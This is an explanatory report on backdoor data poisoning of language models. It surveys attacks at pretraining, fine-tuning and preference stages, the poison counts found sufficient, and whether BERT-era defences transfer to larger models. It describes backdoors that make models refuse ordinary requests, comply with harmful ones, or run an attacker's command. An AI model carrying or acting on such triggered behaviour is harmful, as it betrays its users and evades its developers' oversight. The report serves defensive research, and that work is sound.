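# Do defences against backdoor data poisoning built for BERT-sized models work on billion-parameter language models?

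## What is a backdoor, and how does poisoned training data create one?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or some feature of the context. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor usually passes them.

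The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor to 2017, when researchers trained an image classifier to misread any picture containing a small patch. NIST separates backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and it tends to show up in the usual performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor is more flexible than either, because the attacker can add the trigger to new inputs long after training.

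Much of the research on defending text models used small classifiers such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The models now in wide use generate text, and many are thousands of times larger. Both differences could affect whether the older defences still work.

### Parameters, encoders and decoders

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps to bring the model's output closer to the output in the training examples. Models range in size from millions of parameters to over a trillion, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). In this report, "BERT-sized" means roughly 100 to 350 million parameters, and a "large language model" is one that generates text and has at least about a billion parameters.

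BERT is an encoder. It takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a representation of each token from the tokens on both sides of it. In its first round of training, it learns to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of the total, from the rest. To adapt BERT to a task, a developer adds a small layer, the classification head, which uses the model's representation of the whole text to choose among a few labels. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on labelled examples of the task. Van Duijn and colleagues say this usually requires a few thousand examples. The resulting model, such as a spam filter or a sentiment classifier, can only output one of its few labels.

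A decoder, such as a GPT model, predicts the next token from the tokens before it, appends the prediction to the text and repeats. It can therefore output any text.

BERT is an encoder, while a 7-billion-parameter chat model is a much larger decoder. If a defence works on BERT but fails on the chat model, we can't tell whether size or model type is responsible. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) separates the two by presenting matched pairs of encoders and decoders, trained on the same data with the same recipe, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters.

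### The stages of training, and who can reach the data

A BERT-style classifier goes through two training stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, but a chat model or agent goes through more, and a different set of people can change the data at each stage.

Pretraining teaches a decoder to predict the next token in a corpus of text, often trillions of tokens long and mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into the corpus. NIST also notes that some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only add documents to the corpus, up to 0.1% of it, and who does not know the model's design or how the developer will train it afterwards.

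The later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate, but that the feasibility of doing so in practice is less well studied. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. Crowdworkers who make these comparisons could tamper with them. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that pretraining, instruction tuning and learning from human feedback all rely on partly untrusted sources.

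An outsider can poison reinforcement learning by supplying some of the problems, even though the model writes its own answers and a program may check them, e.g. against the solution to a mathematics problem. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) mixed 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data, into this stage without changing the checking program. In their mathematics experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave harmful answers to 75.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 10.7% for the same model trained only on clean data.

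Hu and colleagues point out that developers usually curate post-training data privately, so the web is the natural route for an outsider. Experiments that poison fine-tuning data therefore represent attacks that depend on a corrupt supplier, an insider, or a developer who downloaded a public dataset without checking it.

### From poisoned examples to a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) breaks the standard attack on a classifier into three steps. First, the attacker picks a trigger, typically something rare in ordinary text. Next, the attacker inserts it into some of the training examples and changes the labels of those examples to the target label. Finally, training on both clean and poisoned examples creates the backdoor.

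Why this works is easiest to see from the quantity that training minimises, the loss. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, write it in two parts:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c),\, y_c) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b),\, y_b)\right]$$

$f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The pair $(x_c, y_c)$ is a clean input with its correct output, and $(x_b, y_b)$ is a triggered input with the output the attacker wants. Each loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the example's output. The clean part is small when the model does its normal job well, and the backdoor part is small when the trigger produces the attacker's output. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor part relative to the clean part.

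If the trigger is rare, hardly any clean example contains it, so training on the clean examples does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the target output. A model with enough parameters can therefore fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

An attacker who only supplies data has no direct control over $\lambda$. Cheng and colleagues write the loss as one sum over the clean examples plus another over the poisoned ones, so the number of poisoned examples determines the weight of the poisoned part. The victim runs an ordinary training procedure on a file that contains both. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant count sufficed for large models as the clean data grew, which means the required rate fell.

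The three steps above describe dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples carry a false label. In clean-label poisoning, they keep their correct label. To make a trigger mean "positive", the attacker adds it only to texts that really are positive, so someone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. Clean-label attacks are weaker, however. NIST says they typically need more poisoned examples, and Xu and He report in their conference tutorial, *Security Challenges in Natural Language Processing Models*, that the simple version is ineffective on a standard sentiment dataset. This is probably because a positive text already contains words that account for its label, so the model gains little from also using the trigger.

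An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data and leave the training to the victim, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. In direct weight editing, the attacker alters selected parameters of an existing model, then perhaps uploads it to a public site for others to download. The difference matters to defenders because a developer whose data was poisoned can search the dataset for the poisoned examples, while someone who downloads an edited model has no such dataset to search.

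The distinction is less clear in published experiments than in the definitions. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which a stranger posting on the web would not know.

### A sentiment classifier with a rare-word trigger

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to label every review containing a certain rare word as positive. The clean training set has 9,900 reviews (all numbers in this example are invented). The attacker adds 100 negative reviews, each with the rare word inserted and the label switched to positive. The poison count is then 100, and the poisoning rate is 1%.

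To measure the backdoor's effect, a tester takes 1,000 new reviews, half negative and half positive, and makes a copy of each with the trigger, the rare word, inserted. The model labels 480 of the 500 negative copies and 495 of the 500 positive copies as positive. It labels 915 of the 1,000 originals correctly. The same classifier trained without poison labels 920 of the originals correctly, 460 in each half, and the rare word has no effect on it.

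| Measure | With backdoor | Without backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (1,000 originals) | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Attack success rate (500 triggered negative reviews) | 96.0% | 8.0% |
| Share labelled positive (all 1,000 triggered reviews) | 97.5% | 50.0% |

Clean accuracy is the model's normal performance on inputs without the trigger. Here it has dropped by half a point, which no user would notice. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, here 480 out of 500. This count excludes positive reviews because the model should call them positive anyway. Cheng and colleagues call this stricter version the "label flip rate". The bottom row of the table shows that without this exclusion, a classifier with no backdoor appears to have one that works half the time.

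In the sentiment test of Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat has an "attack success rate" of about 54% before any poisoning, roughly what one would expect if half the test inputs already belonged to the target class. An attack success rate therefore means little without the rate for an unpoisoned model. In the invented example, a perfect defence would reduce the rate to 8%, the classifier's ordinary error rate on negative reviews.

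A good defence lowers attack success a lot and clean accuracy hardly at all. A defence from the BERT era "transfers" if it also does this on a large language model. Defences that sort examples into poisoned and clean have two further error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Even a low false rejection rate can remove many clean examples. At a rate of 5%, a filter on the training set above would discard 495 clean reviews to catch at most 100 poisoned ones.

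### When the target is a behaviour

A chat model takes a request and writes an answer. The loss has the same two parts as for a classifier, but $y_b$ is now a string of tokens instead of a label. The attacker usually wants a behaviour that many different answers would satisfy, such as refusing to help, praising a product or inserting an insult, rather than one exact string. To score the attack, a tester needs a rule or judge that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour.

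Li and colleagues tested five data-poisoning attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat with two target behaviours. One was refusing ordinary requests. The poisoned models refused 90% of the time on average with the trigger and 1% without it. The other was a jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned models complied 90% of the time on average with the trigger and 10% without it.

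In the same experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of the harmful requests before it was poisoned. The poisoned versions complied with an average of 89% when the trigger was present, only about five points more. Without the baseline, the 89% would look like evidence of a powerful backdoor.

The way to measure a backdoor's success also depends on the behaviour it triggers. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. For a switch from English to German, they counted the outputs that switched, and for compliance with harmful requests, they used another language model to classify the answers. They also tested inputs with a similar but wrong trigger to see how specific the backdoor was to the right one.

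A backdoor can also make an agent take an action. Hu and colleagues planted one that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached an attack success rate of 92.7% with a trigger that can occur naturally in the user's environment. They counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that an attacker gets many tries, so this rate is not comparable with the single-attempt rates above. The backdoor did not show up in general benchmark scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

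### Where a defender can act

Surveys classify backdoor defences differently. Xu and He use only two stages, training and test, while *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses three: data filtering, training and inference. Sorting defences by what the defender works on gives five groups, and which of these are available depends on the defender's access.

1. The data. A developer can look for poisoned examples and remove or neutralise them before the model learns from them. This requires the training set, which people who download a finished model rarely have.
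2. Later training. Further training on clean data may weaken or erase a backdoor from an earlier stage, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.
3. The weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can try to disable the backdoor by changing parameters, or the internal signals they produce, directly.
4. Inspection of the finished model. Before deployment, a defender can try to establish whether the model has a backdoor at all, and perhaps reconstruct the trigger.
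5. Use. While the model is running, a defender can screen inputs for triggers and outputs for signs that a backdoor has fired. For a business that rents a model through an online service, this is often the only practical option.

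## Why was most defence research done on BERT-sized models?

By 2022 researchers had proposed text defences at all five of these points, usually testing them on BERT or a smaller model. They worked on classifiers largely because backdoor research began with image classifiers, and because labelled datasets make an attack's success easy to measure. They used small models mainly because of cost and which models they could download.

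### A setup from image classification

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced *ONION*, a defence that deletes out-of-place words from the input. They described backdoor research at the time as mainly about computer vision. They found only one earlier defence for text, and it was built for LSTMs, an older kind of network than BERT.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed RAP, a defence that adds a word to each input and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Their paper traces the attack to the 2017 experiment with patched images. Text researchers kept the design and the attack's name, BadNet, but replaced the patch with a rare word.

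Several defences for text were adapted from defences for images. STRIP, which perturbs an input repeatedly and checks whether the prediction changes, came out for images in 2019, and the same researchers had a version for text that year. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which mixes a suspect model's weights with those of the original BERT, used an image defence from 2018 as one of its two baselines.

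An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and the attacker picks one as the target. Among text models, a classifier fits this setup with the fewest changes, and by 2020 BERT was a popular choice. But the setup works with any number of parameters, so it explains why researchers used classifiers better than it explains why they used small models.

### Labels make an attack easy to score

Studies in this literature often use two datasets, SST-2 and AG News. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles labelled by topic, with four topics in all. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) lists 6,920 training sentences for SST-2, averaging 19 words, and 108,000 training texts for AG News. Researchers can calculate the attack success rate on either dataset just by counting the labels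 the model outputs.

Cui and colleagues also released a toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defences, and ran their benchmark on sentiment, toxicity, spam and topic classification. The toolkit probably helped keep later work in the same setup, because new defences were easiest to compare with old ones there.

The score still has to be compared with that of unpoisoned models, which was around 20% in tests by Cui and colleagues. They also pointed out that some triggers change a text's meaning, in which case the new label may be correct.

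When a model generates text, a tester needs a judge to measure even its normal performance. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 10 when they tested *CROW*, a defence that fine-tunes a model to keep its internal signals steady from layer to layer.

Still, researchers can use easy datasets with large models. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used SST-2, AG News and a dataset of harmful requests to plant backdoors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. So convenient labels and what the field inherited from computer vision mostly explain why early work was about classification, rather than why it used small models.

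### What the experiments cost

Comparing attacks and defences requires training many models. Cui and colleagues used four attacks, three datasets, four poisoning rates above zero and three settings for which labels to poison, so a full grid would take 144 poisoned models. Testing five training-time defences against each attack on each dataset adds another 60.

One graphics card (GPU) is enough to train BERT. BERT-base, the version in most of these papers, has about 110 million parameters. Ordinary training with Adam, a standard optimiser that Yang and colleagues used, takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages. BERT-base therefore needs under 2 gigabytes, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, more than a single card with 40 or 80 gigabytes can hold. These figures leave out the memory for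 intermediate results.

Small models also made it practical to run defences that need hundreds of calculations per input. ONION uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the whole text, and then again with each word removed. Yang and colleagues count $l + 1$ calculations for a text of $l$ words, which is over 200 for a typical IMDB film review. The small version of GPT-2 used in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) has 117 million parameters, about as many as BERT-base. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who propose a defence called *ConfGuard* that looks for runs of abnormally confident output, object that repeated inference of this kind is too slow for large language models in real-time use.

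Pretraining is far more expensive. Anwar and colleagues report that the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 184,320 GPU-hours to train, or about 21 years on a single GPU. At the consumer prices they assume, $1.10 to $1.50 an hour, that costs $200,000 to $280,000, which they round to $300,000. The 70-billion-parameter model cost more than $2.5 million. They call this cost a key factor limiting research on poisoned pretraining data.

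An attacker does not have to pay for the model's training run. Anwar and colleagues cite work in computer vision in which $60 was enough to poison web-scale training data by editing public content. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the same attack on a language model has to pay for a training run, and may have to pay for several to test a defence.

However, the cost of pretraining explains little about why researchers fine-tuned BERT instead of something bigger, because they downloaded BERT already pretrained. The fair comparison is between the expense of fine-tuning a small model and that of fine-tuning a large one, and that gap has narrowed a lot. Min and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With 100 clean examples and one 40-gigabyte GPU, their repair took 2.2 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.35 minutes on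 the 13-billion-parameter version. The slowest of their five models took 3.78 minutes. Planting the backdoors took additional training, also with LoRA.

By 2024, cost was no longer a good reason to test a fine-tuning defence only on BERT, though it was still a good reason not to pretrain a poisoned 70-billion-parameter model.

### Which models researchers could download

Many defences need access to the model's weights, and researchers usually need it too when they plant a backdoor for testing. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence that replaces suspicious tokens while the model is writing, gives Llama and Mistral as examples of models that anyone can download and adapt. Both date from 2023.

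This explanation is only partly right, because large open models existed before then. EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021, and Meta released its OPT models in 2022. But these were trained only to predict the next token, while Llama 2 also came in a chat version, which gave researchers a model much closer to the assistants the public had started to use.

Open weights also let researchers share backdoored models. Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen only on backdoored models from three earlier attack papers. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to behave safely even when its internal signals shift as a trigger would shift them. Zeng, Sun and colleagues took two of their eight test models from researchers who had poisoned the preference-training stage, then put their own backdoored models online.

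### Defences by size of model

The table lists defences by the year their papers first appeared. CUBE, by Cui and colleagues, clusters the training examples and discards the small clusters. GraCeFul, from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), filters the training data of generative models. Feature clamping, by Zeng, Niu and colleagues, resets suspicious internal signals while the model runs. They also tested two other defences from 2026, RepGuard and DeCE.

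| Defence | Tested by | Year | Models | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Qi and colleagues | 2020 | BiLSTM, BERT-base | Up to about 110 million | Sentiment, offensive language, news topic |
| RAP | Yang and colleagues | 2021 | BERT-base | About 110 million | Sentiment, toxicity |
| CUBE | Cui and colleagues | 2022 | BERT-base, with RoBERTa-base for the clustering | About 110 to 125 million | Sentiment, toxicity, news topic |
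| Fine-mixing | Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | BERT-base | About 110 million | Sentiment, sentence pairs |
| CleanGen | Li, Xu and colleagues | 2024 | Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | Chat, code |
| BEEAR | Zeng, Sun and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | Harmful requests, code |
| CROW | Min and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-Chat and CodeLlama-Instruct (two sizes each), Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 to 13 billion | Slanted sentiment, refusal, code |
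| GraCeFul | *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples* | 2024 | Vicuna-7B, among others | 7 billion (Vicuna) | Question answering |
| ConfGuard | Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-7B-chat | 7 to 8 billion | Question answering, chat |
| Feature clamping, RepGuard, DeCE | Zeng, Niu and colleagues | 2026 | Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 to 9 billion | Sentiment, news topic, harmful requests |

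The four defences from 2020 to 2022 used models of up to about 125 million parameters, while those from 2024 onwards used models of at least 7 billion. The claim that most mitigation work targets BERT-sized models therefore fits well until about the end of 2023. In October 2023, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* still proposed a defence for text classifiers and listed five existing ones for comparison, including ONION, RAP, STRIP and CUBE.

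The claim that most defence research is done on BERT-sized models is now out of date for new work. Three more defences from 2026, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, *TraceGuard* and *Plato's Form*, mention large language models in their full titles. The claim may still be true of the literature as a whole, which includes several years of BERT papers. A dozen selected defences can show when the change happened, but not what share of all defence research used BERT-sized models.

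Researchers' descriptions of their field have changed more slowly than the research shown in the table. In June 2024, Li, Xu and colleagues wrote that defences for text generation had received less study than those for classification. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues still called research on defending large language models limited. A year later, Zeng, Niu and colleagues referred to "extensive defense research" on these models. People who propose a new defence have some reason to stress how little came before it, so the earlier remarks may somewhat understate the work that existed.

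The newer papers also re-test older defences. Wang and colleagues ran ONION on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li, Xu and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning and pruning on the models they studied, as did Min and colleagues. These comparisons provide some of the evidence on transfer, but they come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned the old one as carefully as their own.

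### The gap above 13 billion parameters

A 7-billion-parameter model is about 64 times the size of BERT-base. The largest models have over a trillion parameters, at least 77 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model that is the largest in the table. In relative terms, the untested range above 13 billion is therefore at least as wide as the gap between BERT-base and a 7-billion-parameter model. We don't know exactly how wide it is, because the developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes.

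The tests summarised in the table also introduced backdoors only after pretraining, through fine-tuning or preference training. They therefore don't cover poisoning of the web text used in pretraining, which is the training data an outsider can most easily reach.

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues called both poisoning attacks on large language models and the defences against them "critically underresearched". They knew of no demonstration that an attacker could poison a language model's pretraining data, though they knew of reasons to expect it. Work on detecting backdoors in finished models had mostly dealt with image classifiers, and they doubted that methods which search for the trigger would cope with the far larger number of possible text inputs. They suggested that researchers continue training from the public checkpoints of open models as a cheaper substitute for pretraining, and that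 developers add harmless dummy poison to their own pretraining data to check whether it takes effect.

Their judgement is now out of date for attacks. Hu and colleagues list four studies of pretraining poisoning from 2025 and 2026, including the one by Souly and colleagues, and add their own. The table shows plenty of work on defences since 2024, but on models poisoned at a later, cheaper stage of training.

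## How easily are billion-parameter models backdoored by poisoned data?

Billion-parameter models are quite easy to backdoor with simple behaviours. In several experiments, a few hundred poisoned examples, and sometimes fewer than a hundred, were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and adding more clean data barely helped. More demanding backdoors took thousands of examples or didn't work. It is less clear whether size itself makes a model more vulnerable. Most evidence suggests it does, but there are some exceptions.

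### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, were among the first to poison models with billions of parameters. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each with written instructions. Developers often build the training data from public collections that anyone can add to. The attacker in this study can slip a few dozen to a few hundred examples into such a collection but has no access to the model's weights. Wan and colleagues tested the attack on versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

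In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model treat any text as positive if it mentioned a certain name. The training data came from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples from each, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of it. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 datasets not used in training. This is a harder test for the attacker than the usual experiment on a BERT classifier, where the model is poisoned and tested on the same task.

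With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive. Clean-label poisoning was weaker, as usual, with rates of 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter one. The 11-billion-parameter model's error rate was about the same as the 3-billion one's, which was already close to 100% and could not rise much further. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. With clean-label poison, the smallest model mislabelled only 24.8% of triggered texts.

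Wan and colleagues also tried a universal attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the name appeared. This time the largest model was least affected. On tasks not seen in training, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score by an average of 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0 points. It lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points, partly because inserting a name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. The same researchers, using the same family of models, therefore found that size had opposite effects for two target behaviours.

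### Poisoned human feedback

Later that year, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked preference training in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In the version they studied, a developer trains a reward model on human comparisons so that it gives better answers a higher score, then uses those scores to train the chat model by reinforcement learning. The attacker, who is one of the people making the comparisons, writes prompts that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as better, hoping to create a jailbreak backdoor that works for any harmful request.

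The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr measured its accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which it scored the harmless answer higher. When they poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% at 7 billion parameters and from 76.3% to 45.1% at 13 billion, so at both sizes the model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy was about 28% at both sizes. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at its usual level.

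The chat model was much harder to corrupt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the attacker's prompts are still in the data, but the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer controls the answers or their scores. The backdoor showed up in the chat model's answers only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100), a rate Rando and Tramèr call likely impractical for a real attacker. A narrower backdoor, for requests about one harmful topic, worked at 3%.

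Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between the two sizes at either stage. This is fairly weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and to save money, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train chat models of both sizes. They say that settling the question would require tests on larger models.

### 250 documents in pretraining

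Pretraining experiments used to let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which becomes a very large amount of text as models and their training sets grow. Souly and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a backdoor.

They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after an earlier study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus,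 and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also succeeded at every size with 500 documents, but it failed with 100. This backdoor therefore needs somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the standard 600-million-parameter ones.

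The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the poisoning rates are easy to work out:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ poisoned tokens}$$

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The first rate is for the 600-million-parameter model and the second is for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after reading about the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. This also supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents is what counts.

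Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude backdoor than gibberish, one that makes the model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack had similar success once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. They also poisoned checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and almost at the end. Each needed about the same amount of poison to learn the backdoor, regardless of how much clean text it had already trained on. A backdoored Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks.

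When a single training batch contained a lot of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps that include poison matters as well as the number of examples. Real attackers probably couldn't concentrate their documents in this way, because developers shuffle the corpus.

### Poison count or poisoning rate?

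Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data more widely in their fine-tuning experiments. They planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

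They fitted a formula to these results, with $\beta$ for the poison count and $n$ for the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Because of this small increase, the paper's title says "near-constant" rather than "constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

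They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor that makes the model switch to German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The required poisoning rate was therefore at least 5% in the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% in the largest. The jailbreak backdoor took more examples than in Llama. The researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

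However, the number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate of GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In this experiment, the learning rate, a routine choice by the developer, affected that number far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did.

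The number of poisoned examples also seems to be decisive in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Guo and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well across training sets of different sizes as long as the amount of backdoor data stayed the same.

All this is what one would expect, since clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so do little to weaken the backdoor.

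Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for preference training. They poisoned 3% of the data and ran the reinforcement learning stage for two passes instead of one. The chat model was trained on more poisoned prompts than in a single pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. They took this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. I think this is suggestive at most, because training on the same prompt twice is not the same as training on two different ones.

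 A cleaner test would keep the poisoned prompts fixed and vary the number of clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

The poisoning rate does matter for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of unpoisoned models. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They did not test backdoors, so this result doesn't conflict with the 250-document result.

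### Why a constant count favours the attacker

The table compares two kinds of attacker for the four model sizes in the pretraining experiment. One needs 250 poisoned documents regardless of corpus size, and the other needs to poison 0.1% of the corpus's tokens. The figures follow from 20 training tokens per parameter and 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
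|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

If attacks needed a fixed percentage, poisoning the largest of these models would take about 22 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest, so larger training sets would offer some protection. With a constant number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus also gives an attacker more places to insert text. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says "almost anyone can create this content".

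A constant count also makes it harder to prevent backdoors by filtering the data. If an attacker publishes 2,500 poisoned documents and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 could still be enough to backdoor a model.

We don't know how far the pattern continues. The largest corpus Souly and colleagues tested had 260 billion tokens, while developers now often use trillions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000004% of the text, a far smaller share than any they tested.

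### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The pretraining experiment can't fully isolate the effect of model size, because the larger models also trained on more data. The extra clean data might dilute the poison slightly while the extra parameters make the model learn from it faster, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, researchers need to train small and large models on the same dataset.

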